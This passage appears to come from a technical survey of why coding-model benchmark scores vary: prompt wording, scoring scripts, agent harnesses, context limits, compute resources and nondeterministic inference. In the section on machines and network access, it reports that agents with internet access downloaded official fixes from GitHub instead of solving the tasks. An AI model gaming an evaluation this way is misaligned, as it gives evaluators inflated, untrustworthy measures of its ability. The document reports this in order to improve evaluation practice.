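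Training can reduce sensitivity to wording. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on data with typos, synonyms and rewritten sentences. Their measure of the performance lost to noisy prompts usually fell by around 4% to 6%, but pass@1 was usually around 1% to 3% lower than after fine-tuning on clean data.

### Reasoning steps and noisy prompts

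Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* that asking models to reason step by step, known as chain-of-thought prompting, did not consistently improve their scores or make them more robust to changes in prompt wording. They tested six models with and without such reasoning on two sets of difficult Python tasks, MHPP and BigCodeBench. They altered only the task descriptions, changing characters, words or sentences. The effect of reasoning depended on the model, the task, the kind of change and how explicit the prompt was. Reasoning might help a model recover from a badly worded prompt, but it might also lead the model to build on an early misreading.

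They also tested whether a model's uncertainty about its early tokens could predict whether its program would be wrong. The predictions scored only about 0.55 to 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

One of their examples is a scheduling task in which each job has a start time and a duration, and the program must choose the shortest job available. With the original description, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B produced a plan to put all the jobs in a queue ordered by duration. After changes such as irregular capital letters, it produced a plan to simulate the passing of time and sort the available jobs at each step. These changes clearly altered the model's approach but not its correctness, since neither program works as printed. The first ignores the start times, and the second never removes a finished job from its list, so it runs forever.

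Reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 slightly less sensitive to word-level changes in the multiple-choice questions in *Brittlebench*. These changes reduced its accuracy by 2.79 points without reasoning and 2.38 points with it.

A coding agent also reads far more than the user's request. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) keeps the request unchanged and rewrites parts of the project's code without changing what the code does. It tests four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, each in two harnesses, on 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. A model that was robust in one harness or project could be the most fragile in another. Sensitivity measured on short prompts may therefore poorly predict how an agent will behave.

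### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

A rewording can change the form of an answer without changing its content, and a strict scorer may then mark a correct answer as wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of models' apparent sensitivity to wording arises this way. They gave seven models the questions from six benchmarks in 12 prompt formats, always with greedy decoding. They scored the answers by the usual automatic methods and again with a language model as judge.

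On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the usual method uses the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options rather than its written answer. Gemma-2's accuracy under this method ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 formats, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Rankings of the four open models also became far more consistent, with the average correlation between formats rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

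None of the six benchmarks involves writing code, but MATH, a set of competition problems, is a useful comparison. Its automatic scorer recognized equivalent mathematical expressions, much as unit tests accept any program that behaves correctly, and model rankings were as stable as with the judge. The weak point for code is the extraction script, as in the translation experiments of Kowalczuk and colleagues, because one wording may lead the model to add explanations that the script cannot handle. An evaluator can check for this by saving the raw answers and rescoring them with a more tolerant script. If the differences between wordings shrink, part of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from the extraction.

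Individual answers can also change with the format even when the average score is stable. Human annotators checked GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 MATH questions in all 12 formats. For 32% of the questions, the model was correct in some formats and wrong in others. Gains on some questions offset losses on others, so the overall score barely changed, but a user asking a single question could still get a wrong answer because of the format.

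### Scoring a model over many prompts

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) proposed testing each model on many wordings of an instruction and summarizing the scores in a way that fits the purpose of the evaluation. They tested 20 models on 39 language and reasoning tasks, using well over a hundred paraphrases for most tasks. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another. For tasks from the BIG-bench collection, they counted only exact matches with the expected answer, so some of this variation may come from the kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues criticized.

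Their measures start from a model's score with each wording:

MaxP = the highest score with any wording

AvgP = the average score over all wordings

Sat = 1 − (MaxP − AvgP)

CPS = Sat × MaxP

MaxP (maximum performance) suits a developer who is building one application and can search for the best fixed prompt. Because the highest of many scores tends to overestimate performance, Mizrahi and colleagues advise confirming the chosen prompt on new examples. AvgP (average performance) suits a company describing a new model to people who will word their requests differently. CPS (combined performance score) suits choosing a model for a platform with many applications, where both the best result and consistency matter. Sat (saturation) is high when the average is close to the maximum.

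In the earlier example, with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, MaxP is 0.9, AvgP is 0.6, Sat is 0.7 and CPS is 0.63. A second model with a success probability of 0.63 for every wording would have the same CPS. A developer of a single application should prefer the first model, and a company whose customers write their own prompts should slightly prefer the second.

When a model's MaxP is far above its AvgP, a lower MaxP can raise its CPS even if AvgP stays the same. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B had a MaxP of 0.74 and an AvgP of 0.17, which gives a CPS of 0.32. If its best wording had scored only 0.60 and its average had stayed the same, its CPS would have been 0.34. Reporting MaxP and AvgP separately avoids this problem.

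Testing many wordings need not take much work or computation. Mizrahi and colleagues had a language model write the paraphrases, and the rankings hardly changed when they removed the faulty ones by hand. For AvgP, an evaluator can keep the total number of samples fixed and spread them over more wordings, as in the last row of the table of variances. MaxP needs more samples because identifying the best wording requires a reliable score for each.

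### Whose prompts a benchmark represents

Averaging over paraphrases of an expert's prompt still measures only how a model performs for people who specify a task as completely as an expert would. Many users give less detail than that. HumanEval's prompts, for example, were written by people who knew what the tests would check, and they often include worked examples.

StudentEval contains 1,749 prompts by 80 students at three American universities who had taken one semester of Python. Babe and colleagues showed them only the first line of a function and at least three tests, with inputs and expected outputs, and asked them to describe the function in English. Codex wrote a program from the first line and the description, and the students saw which tests the program failed. They could then revise the description or move on. The 48 problems resembled their coursework, and for each one an expert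 had written a description that worked with Codex.

In one problem, the program has to turn numbers into letters, with 0 for A and 25 for Z, and start a new string at each −1. One student told the model to build a single string, add a space at each −1, and split the string at the spaces. That prompt had a success probability of 0.8. Another student told the model to create a new string at each −1 and add it to the list. A person might well understand this prompt, but it never produced a correct program.

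Babe and colleagues later drew 200 samples per prompt from each of five other models. With prompts that had failed on a student's first attempt, GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded 10.9% of the time and the open model StarCoderBase 7.8%. With prompts that had worked on the first attempt, GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded 44.8% of the time and StarCoderBase 65.3%. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 48.1% and StarCoderBase 30.4%. A ranking can therefore reverse depending on who writes the prompts, although this comparison may favor StarCoderBase because the successful prompts were those that had worked with Codex. Codex and StarCoderBase both continue a file of code, whereas GPT-3.5-Turbo is a chat model.

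Students saw only one program per attempt, so luck affected what they learned about their prompts. Nearly 10% of the prompts that had worked for a student had a success probability below 0.2 on the smaller models, compared with less than 3% on the larger ones. Babe and colleagues attribute such cases to luck, but the students had used Codex, so some of these prompts may have suited Codex better than the models tested later.

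*StudentEval* leaves open whether the failed prompts were badly worded or incomplete. *Substance Beats Style* (2024) examined this using the same prompts. For each problem, an expert listed the pieces of information that successful prompts usually contained and tracked which ones appeared as students revised their text. Missing information explained the failures better than word choice did, so suggesting alternative wording to students is unlikely to help much. The prompts remained difficult for Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

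Most of the gap between beginners' and experts' prompts comes from how much information they give the model, which experiments with typos and synonyms do not measure. Models that were more robust to wording would not close this gap unless they guessed the missing information or asked for it. In StudentEval, much of that information was in the tests shown on the students' screens. A student who pasted those tests into the prompt, or used an agent that could read them, might get a correct program from the same description.

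## Agent software, reasoning effort and compute limits

An agent can read a project's tests only if its harness (also called a scaffold) lets it open the files. The agent's harness is separate from what Anthropic calls an "evaluation harness", which runs a benchmark's tasks and grades the results.

### From the bug report to the patch

When an agent has to fix a bug in a Python project, the harness first assembles the model's input from general instructions, tool descriptions and the bug report. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that the instructions and tool descriptions take up about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in the open-source harness OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal harness.

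The model replies with an action, such as a search for a function name, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the conversation. Claude Code and OpenCode have separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, while mini-SWE-agent has only bash, a program that runs typed commands. A model that understands the bug can still fail to call the right tools. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Nemotron-3 30B little besides bash on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. In 66% of the runs, the model called tools from its training that were not available, and the run ended.

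After an edit, the model can run tests and use the error messages to correct its work. Some harnesses add their own checks, such as the one Fan and colleagues built, which looks for syntax errors and undefined names whenever the model edits a Python file. Others make testing harder. By default, mini-SWE-agent kills any command after 30 seconds, so a slow test suite has to run in the background. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that runs with a test after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success. Some of that difference may arise because runs that are going well are more likely to reach a final test.

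Every action makes the conversation longer, and the model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, a limit called the context window. As the window fills, the harness can shorten old results, replace them with a summary or end the run.

A run can end because the model declares the work finished or because the run reaches a limit on steps, time or the length of a single response. When Liu and Han ran the model Qwen3.8-27B on 445 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Code's response limit cut off responses in 52 runs, and Claude Code prompted the model to continue. OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue, so a cut-off response ended the work in 34 of its runs, and 33 of those runs failed.

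In these harnesses, the model chooses each action. *Pairing Matters* (2026) also describes harnesses with a fixed workflow, in which the software moves from one stage to the next and the model only supplies the output for each stage.

### When the context window is small

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of one harness on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The first kept the whole conversation in the context window and stopped when it no longer fit. The second began shortening old tool results once the window was half full. It kept the four newest results whole and only the beginning and end of older ones, cutting more as they aged. In one run, it reduced a result from 26,684 characters to 512. The second configuration also told the model to change its approach when the model kept repeating a failing command, and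 corrected a few predictable mistakes in commands.

| Context window (tokens) | Solved with full history | Solved with shortened history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

With the smallest window, the second configuration solved 34 tasks that the first did not, while the first solved only five that the second did not. Chance is very unlikely to explain this gap, although Lewis ran each task only once per configuration. The same settings also helped three other models. Devstral, for example, solved 53 tasks instead of 22. With the largest window, the two configurations were nearly even, with nine tasks solved only by one and ten only by the other.

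The extra successes came from letting the model keep working. With the smallest window, the second configuration took twice as many steps and more than three times as long in total. The experiment does not separate the effect of the shorter history from the effects of the warnings and corrected commands.

A window of 20,480 tokens is also unusually small for this work. Claude Code's opening instructions and tool descriptions would nearly fill it. The result is relevant to people who run models on modest hardware, and perhaps to tasks long enough to fill a large window, but it is a poor guide to how much a harness affects scores in an ordinary benchmark run.

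Fan and colleagues found the same pattern with four other models on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They compared runs that stopped at the limit with four ways of managing the history. Managing the history helped by an average of 35.7 points with a window of 32,000 tokens, 15.9 with 64,000, 5.5 with 96,000 and 2.7 with 128,000. The share of unmanaged runs that overflowed the window fell from 79% to 9% over the same range.

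Choosing between deleting and summarizing old results mattered much less for accuracy. Deleting first and summarizing only if necessary was usually cheapest. A tool for retrieving deleted results made no clear difference, and in more than half of the settings that offered it, no model used it.

A small context window can reverse the ranking of two models. With a 32,000-token window and no context management, the largest Nemotron model, with 550 billion parameters, solved 6.4% of the tasks, while the smallest, with 30 billion, solved 9.4%. When the harness deleted old results, the largest solved 51.4% and the smallest 20.6%.

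### Plans and tools

Fan and colleagues also tested having the model write a plan and update it as it works, with the harness showing the plan to the model at every step. The plan raised the 30-billion-parameter model's score from 13.6% to 25.2%. Without the plan, 69% of that model's runs ended before it had edited anything. The 550-billion-parameter model's score fell slightly with the plan, from 67.8% to 65.8%, but its cost per task fell from $3.31 to $2.33, mainly because it spent fewer steps checking its work after the fix.

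The effect of the tools varied even more. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with the full set of tools and with bash in place of the file and search tools.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, full set | SWE-bench Verified, bash | Terminal-Bench 2.1, full set | Terminal-Bench 2.1, bash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 42.4 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
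| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 43.8 |

The largest Nemotron model could combine several operations in one command, so it did well without the extra tools and cost about half as much on SWE-bench Verified. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 23 points lower on that benchmark when it had only bash, and a third of its runs ended without an edit. On Terminal-Bench, where it already used bash for most of its actions, it scored higher without the other tools. Each figure comes from one run per task, and Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so the differences there are uncertain for every model except the smallest.

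### Comparing complete harnesses

Products such as Claude Code have been developed for a long time and usually run with large context windows, so a different harness has fewer problems to fix. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated some of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks. Switching harness also changed 13%, and switching model changed 26%.

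The harnesses did not reliably solve different tasks either. For two Qwen models, Liu and Han looked at tasks that only one of a pair of harnesses solved in each of two runs. The same harness succeeded both times on five tasks, and a different one succeeded each time on seven. Other papers report that harnesses solved different tasks, but such differences are evidence about the harness only if two runs in the same harness agree more closely. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of game development, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 18 of 47 tasks in Claude Code and 18 in Codex CLI, but only ten were the same. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) reports that two harnesses solved almost the same number of issues with a Qwen model, while each solved dozens that the other missed.

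Some combinations of model and harness produced clear effects. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set of 445 tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. The 33 failures that followed a cut-off response amount to 7.4 points, so they could explain most of the gap if the model would otherwise have solved those tasks. Allowing longer responses on 73 affected tasks raised the number of successful runs from 86 to 99 out of 146, but this improvement could be due to chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, however, OpenCode solved 27 in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. On the larger set, these two harnesses were less than 2 points apart with the same model.

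Dan and colleagues ran three open models on 642 repaired tasks from SWE-bench Pro, using three harnesses: mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi. Scores differed between the best and worst harness by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 points for Kimi K3. Both models scored at least 95% in every harness, so their scores had little room to vary. Inkling, the weakest of the three, scored 91.6% in OpenCode and 84.1% in Pi.

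Other researchers have concluded that the harness matters at least as much as the model. *How good is your harness?* estimates that choosing the best harness improves Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores about as much as choosing the best model. The position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that for long tasks, and among models of similar ability, the harness often has the larger effect.

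These conclusions can all be right, because the answer depends on which harnesses and models a study includes. The choice among three mature harnesses will seem to matter little when the models differ greatly in strength, but one badly connected harness can affect scores more than the choice among similar models. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. They also cite *Agents' Last Exam*, in which five harnesses differed by 4.9 points with one model, and twelve models differed by 16.8 points in one harness. The second example is closer to the situation of a buyer choosing among current products.

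### Why cost varies more than success

*HarnessTax* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) paired seven models with three harnesses, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Pi, on 30 tasks sampled from each of two benchmarks, with three attempts per task. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), *HarnessTax* found that the harness changed cost far more than success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a 40-fold range in tokens per solved task across three harnesses and two models, while pass rates differed by at most 8 points.

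Cost can vary this much because the harness usually sends the whole conversation again at every step. If the opening text has P tokens and each of N steps adds h tokens, the total input is:

total input = N × P + h × N(N − 1) / 2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so a harness with a short opening text can still be expensive. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Liu and Han counted 104 steps per task in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. If each step added 500 tokens in both, Claude Code would use about 4.4 million input tokens per task and mini-SWE-agent about 5.0 million, even though mini-SWE-agent's opening text is one-twentieth as long. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the two took a similar number of steps, and Claude Code cost about twice as much. OpenCode was cheaper than both, at 1.36 yuan per solved task compared with 4.28 in Claude Code, with no detectable difference in success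 between OpenCode and Claude Code.

Prices also depend on caching, because providers charge less for text they have recently processed. Terminal-Bench found that open models running in Claude Code through OpenRouter rarely received this discount, which made them look much more expensive than the same models in the benchmark's own harness, Terminus-2.

### Reasoning effort, tokens and time

A higher reasoning effort makes a model generate more tokens before it acts. The extra tokens can help it find a better solution, as they did for gpt-oss-120B on contest problems. They also take time and money, and may count towards the limit on a response or stay in the conversation, where they take up space in the context window. A model at high effort can therefore reach a token or time limit on a task it would have finished at a lower setting.

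The effect of reasoning can also depend on the harness. When Liu and Han turned off thinking in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score on the 45 hardest tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2.2 points in Claude Code and 3.4 in OpenCode. Each task is worth 2.2 points, so the two increases may well be noise. Even the fall amounts to only about five tasks, and a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time.

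Larger budgets tend to bring diminishing returns. In a machine-learning task by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, runs that used more of their computing budget tended to score higher, but this relationship nearly disappeared among runs that used more than three quarters of their budget. Dan and colleagues found that the median failed run generated 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful one, which suggests that much of a larger budget goes to runs that fail anyway. This does not mean that stopping earlier would help, because hard tasks probably cause both the long runs and the failures.

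A time limit affects some models and not others. On one task in *kw-bench* (2026), Claude Code with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached the two-hour limit after 358 calls to the model and scored 0. With Claude Opus 5.5, it finished in under 25 minutes and got full marks. Results under a time limit also depend on the speed of the servers. Liu and Han gave Claude Code more time with their locally run Qwen models because each step took about twice as long in Claude Code as in the other harnesses.

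A model's score can depend as much on how evaluators grade runs that reach the time limit as on how long the limit is. Dan and colleagues gave each task 50 minutes and then graded whatever changes the agent had made. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 runs, 65 of which still passed, and it scored 94.9%. Counting every unfinished run as a failure would have lowered its score to 84.7%.

### Machines and network access

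An agent installs software, compiles code and runs tests, so its score also depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores at six levels of computing resources, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time. The score was 6 points higher with no resource limit than with the recommended amounts strictly enforced.

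Two separate effects produced this gap. Under strict enforcement, the system killed any task that exceeded its allowance, even briefly, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut these errors to 2.1% but did not clearly raise the score, because most of the affected runs would have failed anyway. Above that level, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4 points, because the agents could now use methods that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of Python packages, which exhausts a small machine's memory before they write any code, while others write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory.

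SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources, and the effect on them was smaller. Five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems, each attempted ten times. Anthropic advises benchmark designers to specify both a guaranteed amount and a higher cut-off, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. It also recommends being skeptical of leads under 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

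Internet access can have a much larger effect, because the solutions to many benchmark tasks are public. Before Dan and colleagues disabled internet access, one frontier model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks, a loss of 114, or almost 16% of the 731 tasks then in the benchmark. Liu and Han discarded their early runs after finding that agents had downloaded the official fix in 71% of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models.

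### How evaluators report scores in 2026

A score reported with only the model's name leaves out most of these choices. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists four SWE-bench Verified scores for Claude Sonnet 4: 64.9% in mini-SWE-agent, 70.4% in OpenHands, 72.4% in SWE-agent and 72.7% in the developer's own set-up. Reasoning settings and retry rules may also have differed, so the agent software may not explain the whole 7.8-point gap.

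Current benchmarks disclose more but do not follow a common method. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) describes the rules of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. The table compares both benchmarks with *SWE-Bench Pro V2* and two benchmarks from earlier sections.

| Benchmark | Harness and reasoning effort | Attempts per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE | mini-SWE-agent for every model, with separate results by effort | 4 |
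| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Developers' own harnesses and neutral ones, listed separately | At least 5 |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | Developers' own harnesses for most Claude and GPT models, mini-SWE-agent for the rest; high to maximum effort | 1 |
| *sudo L7* | Claude Code for Claude, Codex for GPT, an open-source harness for models such as Kimi | 3 |
| FrontierCode | Best average from all available effort levels | 5 |

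On *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% in Claude Code at extra-high effort, and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9% in Codex at high effort. Dan and colleagues label each result with the harness and effort, which makes clear that the 2.5-point gap is between two complete systems. The gap is weak evidence of how the models would compare if both used the same harness or the highest effort available.

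In their comparison of harnesses, Dan and colleagues counted one attempt per task but reran any attempt that failed after reaching the time limit or suffering an infrastructure fault. They never reran a passing attempt, so the rule could only raise scores. They applied it to every combination, which reduces the risk of favoring one harness, but models that time out more often get more reruns.

Parallel attempts raise a similar problem. A system that writes eight patches and submits the one that does best on its own tests still gives one answer per task. Its score should be compared with those of other systems that use eight times the compute of a single attempt, but readers can only do this if the report mentions all eight patches.

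Evaluators may also leave tasks out. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure difficulties. If a model solved 70% of the 477 and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full set would be 67%.

### One harness for all models or the best for each

A standard harness removes a source of differences between models and makes results easier to reproduce. It also stops a developer from presenting better software as a better model. It is therefore a sensible choice for tracking progress over several years, provided the harness stays the same.

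But identical conditions can favor particular models. Fan and colleagues found that Mistral Medium 3.5 led the largest Nemotron model by 2.8 points on SWE-bench Verified when both had the full set of tools, but trailed it by 24 points when both used bash. Either set-up could serve as the standard. When each model used the set-up that suited it better, the scores were nearly equal, at 68.6% and 69.4%. Training can also make a model dependent on one harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another.

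Epoch AI argues that measuring the most that current systems can do requires using leading products such as Claude Code, even though this makes results somewhat harder to reproduce and takes some extra engineering work. Conn similarly argues that developers need results from the harness they will use. For the strongest models, the advantage of using the model developer's own product may be small. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hardest tasks in three runs with Claude Code, compared with 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 of the other tasks, Claude Code led by about 2 points, and the true lead was probably between 0 and 4.

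Choosing the best-scoring harness for each model can inflate its score through chance, as choosing the best-scoring temperature can. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the best score from three equally good harnesses, each run once, would overstate a model's true score by about 1.3 points on average. A developer that tries twenty configurations of its own model and one of a competitor's gains a larger advantage. An evaluator can avoid this by giving every model the same number of trials on tasks outside the benchmark, then running the chosen configuration on the benchmark.

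If the budget allows, running each model in both a common harness and the one where it scores highest is most informative. If the two scores agree, the harness matters little for that model on those tasks. If they differ, anyone planning to use the model in a third harness should test it there first. Lewis recommends that reports also state the tools, the context limit and how the harness manages it, the time limits, and the rule for choosing the final result. Liu and Han would also report a repeat run alongside every claimed difference between harnesses.

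## Why identical runs score differently

A repeat run usually gives a different score, even if the evaluator changes nothing and sets the temperature to 0 for greedy decoding, which should in principle produce the same program every time. In 2023, Ouyang, Zhang, Harman and Wang sent ChatGPT identical programming requests and got programs that differed in both code and results, even with greedy decoding (recounted in Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026).

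### How rounding can change a program

Computers store most fractional numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example with 0.1, 10^20 and −10^20. Adding the first two gives 10^20, because the 0.1 is rounded off, and adding the third gives 0. Adding the two large numbers first gives 0.1.

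A language model adds long lists of numbers to generate each token. Adding them in a different order usually changes the token scores slightly. This makes no difference if one token is clearly ahead, but if the top two are almost tied, it can swap their ranking. Greedy decoding then picks a different token, and the model continues from different text.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argues that the graphics processors (GPUs) running a model add numbers in a fixed order when it generates text. The standard operations for generating text all work this way, and a GPU that repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time. Many people blame GPUs for the differences between identical runs because a GPU has many cores working at once, and the order would vary unpredictably if each core added its result as soon as it finished.

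Servers combine requests from different users into batches, and the order of the additions depends on the size of the batch. In a large batch, each core can do all the additions for its own part of the work. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits a long sum between several cores and then adds their partial results. The same request can therefore get different answers depending on how busy the server is.

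In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) also report that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can significantly change a model's responses under greedy decoding. Reasoning models are especially sensitive because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought. Some models process each token with only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. A tiny difference can change which experts process it, and the later calculations may then differ by much more than a rounding error.

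Thinking Machines Lab solves this by adding the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This takes longer, mainly because small batches can no longer use the fastest method. A summary on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that 1,000 repetitions of a request produced 80 different outputs before the change and one after it. In a speed test, the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. The code is public, and Willison (2025) points to a demonstration with the open model Qwen3-8B. Calculating with more digits also helps, since smaller rounding errors change the top token less often, but it takes more memory and time.

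Only whoever runs the model can apply these fixes, so evaluators who use a model through a company's interface cannot. A run that the fixes make repeatable may still be unrepresentative of the model's usual performance.

### Ten runs of twelve set-ups

For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured how much these differences affect a benchmark score. They tested three open models on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Qwen3-32B is a general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it trained further for coding agents, and Devstral-2 is a larger model also trained for that work. Each model ran in two harnesses: nano-agent, a minimal one the researchers wrote, and R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers used to train it. Each combination ran at temperature 0 and at the temperature the model's developers recommend. Ten runs of each of the twelve set-ups produced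 60,000 task attempts.

The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved, followed by the standard deviation of the ten scores.

| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
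| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature 0. Someone who saw only those two scores might think the second came from a better model.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread in any of the six pairs and seemed to increase it in four. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the increases may be due to chance. But the results clearly show that measuring an agent's score at temperature 0 still requires repeated runs.

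The effect of temperature on the average score depended on the model. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks in nano-agent at a temperature of 1.0 but only 20.4% at 0. Chance can't explain this 11-point difference, which has a standard error of about 0.45 points. For Devstral-2, the difference was 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.6, so there is no evidence of an effect. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration makes DeepSWE-preview better at solving problems. Greedy decoding may instead make it worse, for example by causing it to repeat itself, because it was trained for a temperature of 1.0. Following the usual advice to lower the temperature for the best pass@1 would have reduced this model's score by about a third.

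The standard deviations are about what we would expect if each task were a separate toss of a biased coin, with probability p that the model solves it. With N tasks, the variance of the score from one run to the next is the average of p(1 − p), divided by N. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks implies an average p(1 − p) of about 0.11. Two runs disagree on a task with probability 2p(1 − p), so they would disagree on about 22% of the tasks, or more than 110 of them. The score moves by only a point or two because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others.

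For smaller benchmarks with an equally uncertain mix of tasks, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of roughly 3.6 points on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench and 5 points on a set of 45.

### From one token to a different outcome

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared pairs of runs token by token. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the first difference appeared at a median of token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) delayed the first difference, but two runs still diverged within the first 1% of their length.

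One of their examples comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The task was to let programmers loop directly over a `Paginator`, an object that divides a list into pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. The model then wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" in the first run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the second. The first run's opening command searched a single file, while the second run's searched a whole directory. The first run eventually put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, but the second run succeeded.

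The choice of words probably mattered because it led to different commands, which put different search results in the conversation. It may not have caused the failure, though. The first run found the right file, so the model could still have put the method in the right place, and many other tokens differed by then.

At temperature 0, an agent's results vary far more than those of a model writing one short function. For Codex on HumanEval, 100 attempts at temperature 0 solved only about 3 points more than one attempt did. For Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0, going from one attempt to five added 24.9 points, the largest gain in any of the twelve set-ups. (The introduction and conclusion of the paper describe 24.9 points as the largest gap between the best and worst cases, but the paper's own results include larger ones.)

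The table shows how often two of the set-ups, both run at the recommended temperatures, succeeded at least once in five attempts and how often they succeeded in all five.

| Set-up | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4 | 52.9 | 15.5 |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5 | 76.2 | 49.1 |

DeepSWE-preview solved 37.4% of the tasks in some but not all of five runs, which is the difference between its pass@5 and its pass^5. For Devstral-2, the figure was 27.1%. Another run can change the score on these tasks, and DeepSWE-preview had more than twice as many of them as tasks it solved every time.

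### Variation on longer projects

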